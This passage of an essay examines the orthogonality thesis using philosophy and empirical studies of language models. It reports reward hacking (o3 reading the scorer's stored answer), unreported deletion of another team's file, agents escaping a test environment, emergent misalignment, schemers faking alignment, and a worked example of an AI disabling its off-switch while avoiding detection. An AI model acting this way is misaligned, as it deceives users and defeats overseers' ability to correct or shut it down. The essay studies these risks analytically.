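Yudkowsky lists six ways to resolve the conflict. Four of them reject indifference:

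- There is a hidden flaw in the reasoning that makes a paperclip maximiser seem possible.
- A paperclip maximiser isn't really intelligent, even if it can build Dyson spheres.
- It doesn't truly understand what is right, however well it predicts people's moral opinions.
- It must fall short of being an intact mind in some way that also makes it less capable.

The remaining two reject one of the other claims:

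- Nothing is right, because a true moral argument would have to convince everyone and no moral argument convinces a paperclip maximiser.
- What is right need not motivate everyone who understands it.

Refusing to call the machine intelligent, or to say that it understands, would not change what it does. The same is true of denying that its moral judgements are sincere, as Dung's strong internalist does. A hidden flaw or a disabling defect would give people less to fear from such machines, but somebody would have to find the flaw, or explain why indifference to morality would make a machine worse at physics or strategy.

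The nihilist conclusion that nothing is right is an overreaction. It assumes that a true moral argument must convince every mind. Yudkowsky points out that this requirement doesn't meet its own standard, since a paperclip maximiser doesn't care whether a goal has to be compelling to everyone.

Giving up universal motivation is a much smaller concession for a realist. She can still believe that killing people is wrong, and that anyone who denies it is mistaken, while accepting that some minds would not care. Yudkowsky reports that he knows of nobody familiar with the more advanced arguments for orthogonality who still defends the universalist view. This is weak evidence against that view, because people who find those arguments unconvincing may be less likely to study them in depth.

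### One resting point, a few or many

In the picture that Häggström developed from Armstrong's suggestion, an AI's goal may eventually settle as the AI reflects. The Moral Realism Tall Order seems to allow only one goal on which it could settle, the one prescribed by the true morality. Häggström adds that there might be several, because morality may sometimes leave a choice open. Suppose an AI can save only one of two people, and morality favours neither. One AI might choose always to save the younger person in such cases, and another to toss a coin. The two AIs would have different goals, but neither would be immoral.

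Moral realism alone does not determine how many different goals machines could settle on after reflection. If externalism is true, the moral goal may be one of a great many, and a reflecting machine may be no more drawn to it than to the others, even though it is correct. If conditional internalism is true, agents that meet the condition may tend to move towards the moral goal while the rest settle on other goals.

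Knowing the number also doesn't help much in predicting which goal an AI will end up with. Häggström uses the mathematical term "basin of attraction" for the set of starting goals that lead to the same resting point, much as rain falling anywhere in a valley may drain into the same lake. If there were a thousand possible resting points, and the basin of one contained 99% of all starting goals, designers who chose a starting goal at random would nearly always end up with that one.

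### Does the thesis hold if moral realism is true?

The weak form is compatible with moral realism, because moral truths could exist without every intelligent agent discovering them or caring about them. If externalism is also true, an agent can know everything about right and wrong and still want only paperclips.

Rejecting moral realism does not prove the orthogonality thesis either. If there are no moral truths, a superintelligence cannot become good by discovering them, but something else might restrict its goals. For example, an anti-realist could believe that competition leaves only minds that value their own survival.

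If conditional internalism is true, the weak form still holds as long as some highly intelligent agents fail the condition or have desires that outweigh the moral motive. The strong form is at greater risk, because practical rationality may be a single ability that a mind uses both to choose good means and to recognise worthwhile ends. If so, a paperclip maximiser that lacked this ability would plan badly. Parfit's example of a man who ignores pain on future Tuesdays does not support this idea, because the man plans badly only when he fails to allow for his own changes of preference.

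The real threat to the orthogonality thesis is the Tall Order, the claim that every sufficiently intelligent agent would learn the moral truths and obey them. If it were true, the weak and strong forms would both fail for a large class of goals. The practical form could still be true of systems capable enough to do great harm but not intelligent enough to have learned the moral truths.

Even a perfectly moral superintelligence might be deadly. Häggström discusses a case from Bostrom's 2014 book in which the true morality is hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise pleasure minus suffering. A superintelligence that had to obey this morality would try to turn as much matter as possible into "hedonium", the arrangement of matter that produces the most pleasure per kilogram and second. Human brains are far from the best arrangement, so the superintelligence would kill everyone.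 Bostrom suggests that designers who could still choose the AI's values could compromise by reserving the Milky Way for humans and other animals, which would leave about a hundred billion other galaxies for hedonium.

The table shows what four metaethical views imply for each form of the orthogonality thesis. The last column shows what follows if any sufficiently intelligent agent would learn the moral truths.

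| Form | Anti-realism | Realism with externalism | Realism with conditional internalism | Realism with universally overriding motives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | No moral truths stand in its way, though other limits on goals are possible. | Moral truths do not stand in its way, because an agent can know them and not care. | It holds if some highly intelligent agents fail the condition or have stronger desires. | It fails for goals that conflict with morality. |
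| Strong | It depends on whether unusual goals make agents less efficient or less stable. | It depends on the same thing, since moral knowledge alone creates no handicap. | It fails if agents that do not meet the condition are less capable as a result. | It fails for goals that conflict with morality. |
| Practical | It depends on which goals developers' methods produce. | It depends on whether those methods reliably produce a desire to do what is right, or other harmless goals. | It depends on whether those methods produce agents that meet the condition and have strong enough moral motives. | It can hold for systems that have not learned the moral truths, or if morality itself requires harm to people. |

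## Do smarter people and more capable AI systems have better values?

The practical form of the orthogonality thesis depends on what developers' methods produce, and the independence claim depends on how intelligence and values are related in some actual population. Both need evidence from real minds, which here means people and AI systems, mostly language models (programs that learn to predict and write text).

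### Brilliant people, good and bad

Armstrong points out that scientists and mathematicians, the stereotype of highly intelligent people, have varied enormously in their morals. He describes Charles Darwin as very humanitarian, Isaac Newton as vindictive and the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun as amoral. In politics, the physicist Robert Oppenheimer was on the left and the mathematician John von Neumann on the right. A few scientists did evil things. Armstrong names Ted Kaczynski, a mathematician who killed people with homemade bombs, and Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's biological weapons programme in the Second World War. He adds that few scientists have been in a position to show whether they would do such things.

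The list supports the weak form, at least for human levels of intelligence and human goals, because each person on it combined great intelligence with a particular set of values. It is much weaker evidence for the independence claim, because a historian could list many vindictive geniuses even if vindictiveness were much rarer among brilliant people than among everyone else. Testing independence would require comparing the two rates, which Armstrong doesn't attempt. He says only that his examples "hint" that intelligence has little effect on ethics. He also remarks that many scientists held the conventional views of their time, which suggests that even very intelligent people get many of their values from those around them.

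The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, argues that intelligence and values are linked. He grants that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, just as some people with IQs of 180 care mostly about heroin. But he thinks it normally takes some effort to separate intelligence and goals to that degree. He therefore rejects the orthogonality thesis "in its practically-relevant version" and proposes the "Pretty Large Angle Thesis" instead.

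Aaronson's joke can be made precise. If researchers could score people for intelligence and for the goodness of their values, the correlation between the two sets of scores would be the cosine of an angle, so a right angle would mean a correlation of 0. Aaronson doesn't specify an angle, but 75 degrees, for example, would mean a correlation of about 0.26. If the scores followed bell curves, the more intelligent of two randomly chosen people would then have the better values 58% of the time, instead of 50%. The claim that intelligence and values are independent would be false for people, but many brilliant people would still have bad values.

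Aaronson's main argument is about education. He believes that knowledge has improved people's goals as well as their ability to achieve them, by widening their empathy and helping to bring about the abolition of slavery and the emancipation of women. He allows for exceptions, and thinks the world would have been better off if A. Q. Khan, who learned how to build nuclear weapons, had not been taught. But he argues that people who accept the practical version of the thesis can't regard education as a means of moral improvement at all. They must think it good to educate those who already share their values and bad to educate anyone else.

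A commenter on *the orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, a post on the forum LessWrong, replied that Aaronson takes the thesis to claim more than it does, and that whether college makes students more ethical is a hypothesis worth testing. The first point is a little unfair, since Aaronson accepts that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser is possible. The second is stronger, because Aaronson offers no measurements, and slavery ended while wealth, religion and political power were changing as well as education.

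The belief that education improves people is compatible with the practical form of the thesis. Besides making students better at reasoning, schools expose them to particular teachers, classmates and books, and adults choose the books partly for their moral content. Nearly all students also begin with some concern for others, which education can extend to more people. Education could therefore improve these students even if greater intelligence would not improve a machine that lacked that concern.

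Aaronson also calls the Second World War a gigantic test of the thesis. He claims that most professors who supported the Nazis were mediocre, with the physicists Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan among the few exceptions, while the Allies had Niels Bohr, Enrico Fermi, Alan Turing and many others. He argues that the more moral side won partly because its morality attracted more intelligent people. But several of the scientists he names, including Leo Szilard and Lise Meitner, were of Jewish descent and had to flee the Nazis, so their presence on the Allied side doesn't show that intelligence led them there. The Allies also included Stalin's Soviet Union, and von Braun built rockets for Germany. We can't isolate the effect of intelligence on morals from one war, because the sides differed in so many other ways.

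Aaronson suspects that powerful AIs will have several partial, malleable goals, as people do. He thinks that if one of them is the pursuit of wisdom, it would rule out turning people into paperclips. Whether an AI has that goal depends largely on its training.

### Skill in the service of almost any reward

In reinforcement learning, an AI system tries out actions, receives numerical rewards and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned them. Dung argues that systems trained this way already display something like orthogonality. Developers can choose almost any reward function (the rule that assigns rewards) and train a system to become excellent at maximising it, as long as the rewards aren't too rare. (A beginner rewarded only for winning a world championship might never get a reward to learn from.) Even a large model capable of very sophisticated processing can learn to pursue something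 as simple as a video game score.

A system can also become excellent at maximising a reward that its designers chose badly. Dung mentions game-playing programs that move in circles for ever because this earns more reward than playing the game as intended. Such a program may be superhuman at earning reward even though what it does is pointless. Greater skill doesn't correct the mistake in the reward function, and may help the program exploit it.

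This is good evidence that the same training method can direct narrow skills towards many different ends. But Dung calls it an open question whether a wide variety of reward functions could also produce the ability to solve many kinds of complex real-world problem. If only some could, that would limit which rewards could produce a generally capable system and so, indirectly, which goals it could have. For example, a system rewarded only for making paperclips might never learn enough history or psychology to outwit people. Dung also notes that a system's final goals are harder to identify if its developers did not use reinforcement learning.

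A system can also learn a different goal from the one its reward was meant to teach. Suppose a robot gets a reward whenever it reaches the exit of a maze, and every exit in training has a green light above it. The robot could learn to look for exits or for green lights, and it would earn the same reward either way. Developers could tell which it had learned only by testing it in a maze with a green light somewhere else. So developers who choose the reward don't necessarily choose the goal. This weakens Dung's suggestion that the reward function determines a system's final goal, but it doesn't count against the practical form, which requires only that harmful goals can result.

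Dung's doubt about general ability is especially relevant to language models. Their developers use reinforcement learning, but the models acquire most of their knowledge earlier, in pre-training, by learning to predict the next word in vast numbers of human-written documents. Those documents contain human values as well as facts.

### Values that come with the text

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues that the orthogonality thesis "does not apply" to language models because of how they learn. People mostly write what their readers will find acceptable, so a model that learns to predict their writing learns both what they know and what they approve of. When the model answers a question, it chooses a probable continuation of the text so far, and both affect what is probable. A model will very probably continue "Killing innocent people is" with something like "morally wrong", and almost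 certainly not with "a type of motor sport". Developers then strengthen this tendency with reinforcement learning in which people rate the model's answers.

If this is right, the independence claim is false for language models, because the training that makes them knowledgeable also gives them broadly human values. But this would not show that intelligence produces good values. By the same argument, a model trained on the writings of a cruel society would absorb its cruelty along with its knowledge. A model's good values would come from the people who wrote the text and those who rated the answers.

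The text is also less uniform than the argument implies. People have written crime novels, war propaganda and instructions for fraud, and a good predictor must continue a murderer's confession as well as it continues an ethics textbook. The model learns many sets of values and the contexts in which each is likely to appear. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues that this diversity is an advantage because it keeps a model from becoming obsessed with a single goal. But the diversity also means that pre-training alone doesn't determine which values will guide the model's actions.

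Completing a sentence about murder shows that a model knows what most people think. The paper's claim that models seem to get better at moral reasoning as they get better at reasoning in general is also about knowing the right answers. Dung's professor of moral philosophy knew the right answers but had no motivation to act on them. To find out whether more capable models have better values, researchers need to look at what models choose and do.

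### Do more capable models have more similar values?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes and asked which they preferred. The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers presented each pair in both orders, because a model might favour whichever option came first. They then looked for a set of scores that would explain each model's choices. In their statistical model, the score of each outcome varies around an average μ with a standard deviation σ, and the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

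P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Here Φ(*z*) is the probability that a number drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below *z*. If *x* has an average score of 1, *y* has an average score of 0 and both standard deviations are 1, the formula gives Φ(0.71), which predicts that the model will choose *x* about 76% of the time. The better such scores predict a model's choices, the more coherent its preferences are.

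More capable models had more coherent preferences, with capability measured by MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The largest models had circular preferences in fewer than 1% of the groups of three outcomes tested, compared with 25% for a model choosing at random. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the outcome that scored highest in their own preferences more than 60% of the time.

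This coherence is little evidence of whether the models' values are good, since a paperclip maximiser could be perfectly coherent. The scores that different models gave to the same outcomes also became more alike as capability increased, so intelligence and values were not independent among these 23 models.

Not all of the shared values were good. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from the choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. These figures come from curves fitted to many separate comparisons, and the model might reject them if asked directly. Most of the more capable models were more strongly opposed to gaining power by force, which is reassuring, but they also gave lower scores to futures in which their own preferences had changed. The argument for goal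 preservation predicts this, although the researchers stress that it doesn't show today's models actively resisting changes to their values.

In a larger study, *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar clustering. They put 150,000 questions to each of 106 language models and compared the answers with those of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and attitudes. They placed people and models in the same space of ten values, such as tradition, power and concern for others. The greatest distance between any two countries was 0.484, and most models were further than that from even the most similar country. The models clustered tightly, especially the large commercial ones. Smaller models that anyone can download were more scattered.

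Zhang and colleagues also found that models can answer subjective questions inconsistently. When GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 were asked five times to choose the right emoji for each message, they gave inconsistent answers for more than half of the messages. This is a reason for caution about treating any single answer as a settled value, although choosing emojis isn't a moral question. Both studies also rely on models' stated preferences, and a model might act differently when it has a task to finish.

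### Intelligence, human text or safety training?

The two studies suggest different causes for the clustering. Mazeika and colleagues suspect pre-training data, because developers train their models on much of the same text. Zhang and colleagues attribute the pattern to safety training, by which developers deliberately make models stable and controllable. Someone who thinks intelligent minds discover moral truths might offer a third explanation, that the models are converging on the right answers. These explanations make different predictions:

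| What produces good values | A capable model that has read human text but had no safety training | An equally capable system that has never read human text | A capable model after a little bad training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | It has good values. | It has good values. | It keeps its good values, or soon regains them. |
| Human text | It has roughly human values, including human faults. | There is no particular reason to expect good values. | It keeps them if they are closely tied to its knowledge. |
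| Safety training | Its values depend on the context. | It has good values only if safety training gives it some. | It may lose them. |

Nobody has yet built a system like the one in the middle column with general knowledge close to a language model's. The large commercial models in Zhang and colleagues' study differ from the small ones in capability, data and probably the amount of safety training, so we can't tell which difference matters by comparing the two groups.

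Changing only the training of a single model is more informative. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model to share the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, whose members they based on profiles from US census data. The model became less politically biased, even in situations that the training had not covered. The training changed its preferences, and the model did not need to become more intelligent for this to happen. Other researchers have run similar experiments with harmful training.

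### A little bad training

Fine-tuning is further training after a model's main training, usually for a particular task. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes an experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on answers containing code with security flaws. The models learned to write flawed code and also began to give toxic and harmful answers to general questions. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a Chinese model specialised for programming. Researchers call this spread of bad conduct from a narrow task "emergent misalignment".

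The effect did not appear when Betley and colleagues trained models on secure code, or on insecure code framed as educational. The second result is more revealing, because learning to write insecure code was evidently not enough to make the models behave badly. It mattered whether the code seemed to be a harmless teaching aid or something that could hurt an unsuspecting user.

The experiment supports the practical form because it used ordinary training methods on capable models. It only partly supports the claim that language models learn values together with knowledge. Changing a narrow skill altered the models' conduct in general, which would be surprising if skills and values were completely separate. But this connection did not preserve the models' good values. Their training data included billions of human sentences condemning cruelty, and a narrow course of bad training still changed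 how they behaved.

Follow-up studies disagree about how robust the effect is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced it but found it highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. At first, a few good examples appeared to realign a misaligned model almost immediately. When the researchers removed a superficial difference in the data without changing its meaning, the models could repeatedly become misaligned and recover. The paper suggests that some of the reported misalignment may reflect quirks of the datasets and tests rather than a stable change inside the model.

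Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the damage from narrow fine-tuning is broad but uneven, so a model may answer some questions badly and others well. The model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning partly predicted how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. The researchers also varied the learning schedule, but found no strong examples of a model learning the narrow task equally well while staying better behaved in general.

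Researchers also disagree about why training on a narrow task changes a model's behaviour more broadly. Some have found internal patterns that correspond to good and evil "personas", and think that fine-tuning pushes the whole model towards the evil one. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects that this treats models too much like people. It proposes studying the effect as ordinary generalisation, in which a model extends what it has learned to inputs that it represents in similar ways. On either account, a model's behaviour in a new situation depends on what that situation has in common with its training examples. Neither account suggests that a more intelligent model would recognise that bad examples are bad and reject them.

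The misaligned models don't all behave the same way. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports earlier findings that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice tend to give directly harmful recommendations. It introduces a test that measures eight kinds of bad behaviour in each model before and after fine-tuning, with a harmless version of the same training as a control. The test also measures the model's abilities, which matters for the practical form because a model that became both malicious and incompetent would not be an example of high capability with harmful goals.

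A capable model that gives malicious answers may not have a harmful final goal. If a few good examples can reverse its behaviour, or if it behaves badly on some questions and well on others, "disposition" may be a better word than "goal". The experiments show that good values are easier to disturb than *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* implies, but not that narrow training produces anything like a paperclip maximiser.

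### Models that know they are cheating

Many AI models cheat at tasks without any researcher deliberately training them to behave badly. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes models tampering with tests of their abilities. "Reward hacking" means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. In one case, METR asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program for a calculation. The scoring software had already worked out the correct answer to check o3's result. o3's program found this answer in the computer's memory and returned it, after disabling a setting that the scoring software needed to measure the time properly.

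The rate of cheating depended heavily on the task. METR found that o3 cheated in 0.7% of its runs on one large collection of tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of about 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests that cheating may have been more common on RE-Bench because o3 could see the whole scoring program, which made it easier to bypass.

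Earlier programs that exploited their reward, such as one that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners, had no understanding of what their designers wanted. METR argues that ignorance no longer explains this behaviour. After o3 had proposed the plan to take the answer from the scoring software, METR asked it 10 times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it reliably judged its plan acceptable. METR also tried adding instructions to one task, such as telling o3 not to cheat, and ran each version 20 times. The instructions made almost no difference, and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs, though it may have realised that the story was invented.

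This is the clearest evidence that a model can know the right answer without acting on it. It also shows why tests of moral reasoning can't establish that a model has good values. For comparison, METR's human testers could earn money by scoring highly, and METR knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way. But the testers had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and occasionally used them.

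o3 may have wanted high scores, but it may also simply have learned habits that earned reward in training, since reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns reward. METR notes that models receive no reward for their scores in its tests. Armstrong's informal test for goals looks for similar outcomes from different starting points. By that test, o3 did seem to have a high score among its goals on some tasks. It took the stored answer in one, changed what "equals" meant in another, and replaced the scoring program in a third. But on other tasks this goal appeared in fewer than 1% of runs, so it is hardly a final goal that governs everything the model does. METR's findings therefore support a claim slightly weaker than the practical form: current methods can produce capable systems that knowingly act against their users' wishes.

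Later models have cheated too. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic cybersecurity challenges in which they had to find a hidden string of characters. It counted a run as cheating if the model broke the rules or went outside the task, for example by searching the internet for a solution or attacking a computer that wasn't a target. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, gives the results for 475 runs per model. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%.

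When researchers later asked the models about their cheating, the models called it wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Their answers don't show whether they failed to recognise the cheating or failed to admit it. AISI does not assume that the models meant to deceive anyone. It thinks how much a model cheats depends largely on its developers' techniques, including safety training, and not only on how capable it is.

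The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, allows a broader comparison. It measures how often 20 models cheat while doing ordinary tasks for a user, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which a model had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The model deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished the task without reporting the deletion.

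The rates for some of the models were:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI or Anthropic. Models from Nvidia and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

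These results count against the independence claim for current models, because a model's high capability gives some reason to expect less cheating from it. GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon are among the most capable models available, and all three cheat much less often than Grok 4.7 or Gemini 3.8 Flash. But intelligence may not be the cause. The companies with the most capable models may also work hardest to train cheating out of them, and the two Google models probably differ in their training as well as their ability. AISI's results also show no steady improvement across OpenAI's three versions, though the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

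The practical form could be true even if the most capable models cheat least. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. It also mentions an August 2026 Anthropic study, which found that models that had learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour. This resembles emergent misalignment, except that the models learned from exploiting flaws in their training tasks instead of from examples of bad conduct.

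Low rates of cheating also have more than one possible explanation. METR warns that punishing a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating may teach it to cheat in ways the monitor can't detect, and cites experiments in which strong pressure of this kind had that result. A model that is caught cheating in 0.8% of runs may therefore have learned to do what its users want, or it may sometimes cheat too subtly for the test to detect. AISI expects more capable models to find new ways to cheat and perhaps to take more trouble to hide them, which would make the two explanations harder to tell apart.

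## What does the thesis add to the argument that AI is dangerous?

The orthogonality thesis does not by itself imply that AI is dangerous. A brilliant machine that wants only to count sand might be possible even if nobody could build one, and if somebody did, it might stay on its beach and bother no one. The thesis matters because it is one step in a longer argument:

| Step | What it needs from the orthogonality thesis |
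|---|---|
| People can build superintelligent AI and would find it hard to control. | Nothing directly. But if the strong form is false, harmful goals might make an AI weak enough to contain. |
| Such an AI could have final goals that leave out human welfare. | The practical form. The weak form shows only that such an AI is possible in principle. |
| Most final goals give an AI reasons to seek resources and resist interference. | Nothing. This is instrumental convergence, a separate claim. |
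| So superintelligent AI could do enormous harm. | Nothing beyond the earlier steps |
| So superintelligent AI will probably do enormous harm. | A probability for each kind of goal, which no form of the thesis supplies |

The version of the argument that Müller and Cannon criticised for using "intelligence" in two senses leaves out the step about resources and interference. Without that step, we have little reason to fear a machine whose goal is to count sand.

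Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines a longer version by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In this version, by 2070 people will be able to build powerful, goal-directed AI affordably and will have strong incentives to do so. Aligned systems, whose goals are the ones people want them to have, will be much harder to build than misaligned systems that still look attractive to use. Some misaligned systems will seek power over people, and eventually humanity will lose all its power, which will be an existential catastrophe. The orthogonality thesis can't support the claim that aligned systems are much harder to build, because good goals might be easy to instil even if almost every combination of intelligence and goal is possible.

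AI could also be dangerous without having harmful goals of its own, because a perfectly obedient machine could help somebody make a weapon. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) thinks the fundamental danger is the raw power that superintelligence will confer, along with lower barriers to creating dangerous technologies.

### The reassurance that the thesis removes

Some people hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would become good without any help. If they mean that every possible superintelligence must be good, the weak form contradicts them. If they mean only that the systems people build will become good as they become more intelligent, answering them requires the practical form. Neither answer requires an estimate of how common harmful goals are. If intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, people have a reason to check a system's goals even without knowing how many systems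 would have harmful ones.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* concludes that the thesis, properly understood, is so weak that it has almost no practical relevance. But the thesis is relevant if people believe what it denies, and Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, found evidence that they do. In nine studies, they asked 3,895 participants how moral, trustworthy and dangerous AIs of differing intelligence would be. Some of the studies also asked this about people.

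In one study, British participants read about either a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI, whose intelligence rose rapidly from a very low level. The instructions defined intelligence as the ability to achieve whatever goal one is working towards, which is close to Bostrom's meaning. Participants expected the change to improve OmegaAI's moral competence, such as its knowledge of moral norms, and to make it more motivated to avoid harm, help others and be fair. The expected increase in moral motivation was about one standard deviation for OmegaAI and about half that for Tom. Trust in OmegaAI also rose by about one standard deviation, while trust in Tom hardly changed.

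Changes that increased trust in an AI did not always make it seem less dangerous. In that study, OmegaAI seemed very slightly less dangerous after the change, but participants in another study expected a similar change to make an AI both more trustworthy and more dangerous.

These answers aren't all mistakes. A very unintelligent AI may be unable to care about fairness at all, so someone who accepts the orthogonality thesis might still expect some moral motivation to become possible as intelligence rises from a very low level. Two pilot studies avoided this problem by starting with an AI comparable to current models. Participants still rated the AI as more moral after a large increase in intelligence, but these studies did not measure moral motivation separately.

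More capable models tend to agree better with human moral intuitions. Myers and Everett attribute this largely to safety training, and worry that people may attribute it to intelligence instead. People who do so might also trust a capable model that had received no such training.

### Why a harmless goal might lead to harm

Bostrom lists five means that he expects intelligent agents with different final goals to converge on: staying in existence, keeping their final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving their technology and acquiring resources.

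Suppose a machine will make 1,000,000 paperclips if nobody interferes, but there is a 10% chance that its operators will switch it off before it starts. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected output is 900,000 paperclips. Disabling the switch would take as long as making 1,000 paperclips, but would raise its expected output to 999,000. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips will disable the switch, even though it has no fear of death.

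If the operators might catch the machine in the act and shut it down for good, the attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of this is below about 9.9%. A more intelligent machine would be better at avoiding detection, so a goal that makes a weak machine obey could make a powerful one rebel. Bostrom similarly warns that a machine that calculates the decimals of pi might cooperate with people while that helped, but its behaviour would "instantly take a sinister turn" if it expected to calculate more decimals by destroying people.

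A modest goal may not stop an AI from acquiring more and more resources. Bostrom imagines a machine that wants exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could keep acquiring resources to keep checking that there really are 32, as long as it didn't have to give up anything it cared about. But he adds that an agent with reliable expert advisers may have little need to become more intelligent, and that one whose rivals already hold all the accessible resources may be unable to expand.

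Several philosophers doubt that instrumental convergence can support predictions of catastrophe. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow points out that something can be worth having without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their goals, but few try to become billionaires, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. Gallow imagines an AI whose desires are picked at random from all possible desires, and works out which choices it would tend to make. It would favour choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires or give it more choices later. Gallow finds no similar bias towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources, and concludes that the results "at best weakly support" Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe.

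However, a random desire would rarely resemble anything a company would train a machine to want. Companies want AI that can complete long projects, and money, computing power and staying switched on are often useful for such projects.

Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom needs an account of what it means for an action to "promote" a goal, and that the existing accounts don't support the claim that almost any superintelligence would have a reason to acquire extreme amounts of resources. This objection affects claims about what agents have reason to do more than predictions of their behaviour. A machine that always takes the action with the highest expected number of paperclips would disable the switch in the example whether or not it had a reason to.

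Thorstad raises a more serious objection, which is that a catastrophe requires an AI that wants power enough to permanently disempower humanity to get it. More money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with no risk of getting caught, because fairness and other people's welfare also matter to Thorstad. Slight misalignment is not enough for a catastrophe, since an AI that cared a little too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless.

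The orthogonality thesis matters here because a paperclip maximiser has no scruples, so it will pursue power if it finds power useful enough. The practical question is whether developers' methods will produce powerful systems whose scruples are too weak to restrain them. Thorstad doubts that anyone has shown they will. In one informal test, Thorstad told OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. The model refused to infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. But o3's cheating showed that a model's answers don't reliably predict what it will do.

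### From "possible" to "likely"

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that people defend the thesis as a claim about what is possible and then argue as if a harmful goal were likely or almost certain. The post quotes Robert Miles, who made a popular video about the thesis and asked why, without a specific reason, anyone should expect to hit a tiny target in an enormous space of goals.

One specific reason is that, as the post points out, the vast majority of developers want AI whose motivations are compatible with human life. If such an AI is not vastly harder to build than any other, most AIs may have such motivations.

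The post also suggests several other reasons why intelligence and decent goals might go together in practice:

- Developers might build AI to provide limited services instead of giving it open-ended goals.
- The easiest way to build general intelligence might be to copy evolved brains, in which case the copies would have motives like those of the originals.
- An AI might be unable to model social behaviour well without acquiring a genuine sense of social responsibility.

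All of these are compatible with the weak form. The author doesn't estimate how likely they are, but notes that some might hold only in the short term. That could be enough if the first powerful AIs were friendly and could stop later ones from taking over.

Even careful writers can slip from the orthogonality thesis to the claim that intelligence and goals are independent. Myers and Everett say that the thesis is compatible with a positive correlation between intelligence and moral alignment. But they soon write that, if the thesis is true, an AI's intelligence should provide "no diagnostic information" about its goals, which rules out the correlation they have just allowed.

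### Counting goals

The counting argument is meant to supply the missing probabilities. Carlsmith's version concerns "schemers", AIs that behave well in training so that they can gain power later. A model that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to do well in training, but a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because almost any such goal would give it a reason to pretend. There are therefore more possible schemers, so, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce one.

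Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parody of the counting argument. Suppose a neural network is trained on 992 addition examples, each with two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million such pairs. The number of rules that give the right answer to all 992 examples has about 430 million digits, and nearly all of these rules get most other sums wrong. By the logic of the counting argument, the network should almost certainly memorise the examples and fail to learn addition, but such networks do learn to solve new problems.

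Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for doing badly on new examples, and so produced networks that only memorise. These networks answered the training examples almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new ones. Ordinary training avoids such networks, although they vastly outnumber the ones that generalise.

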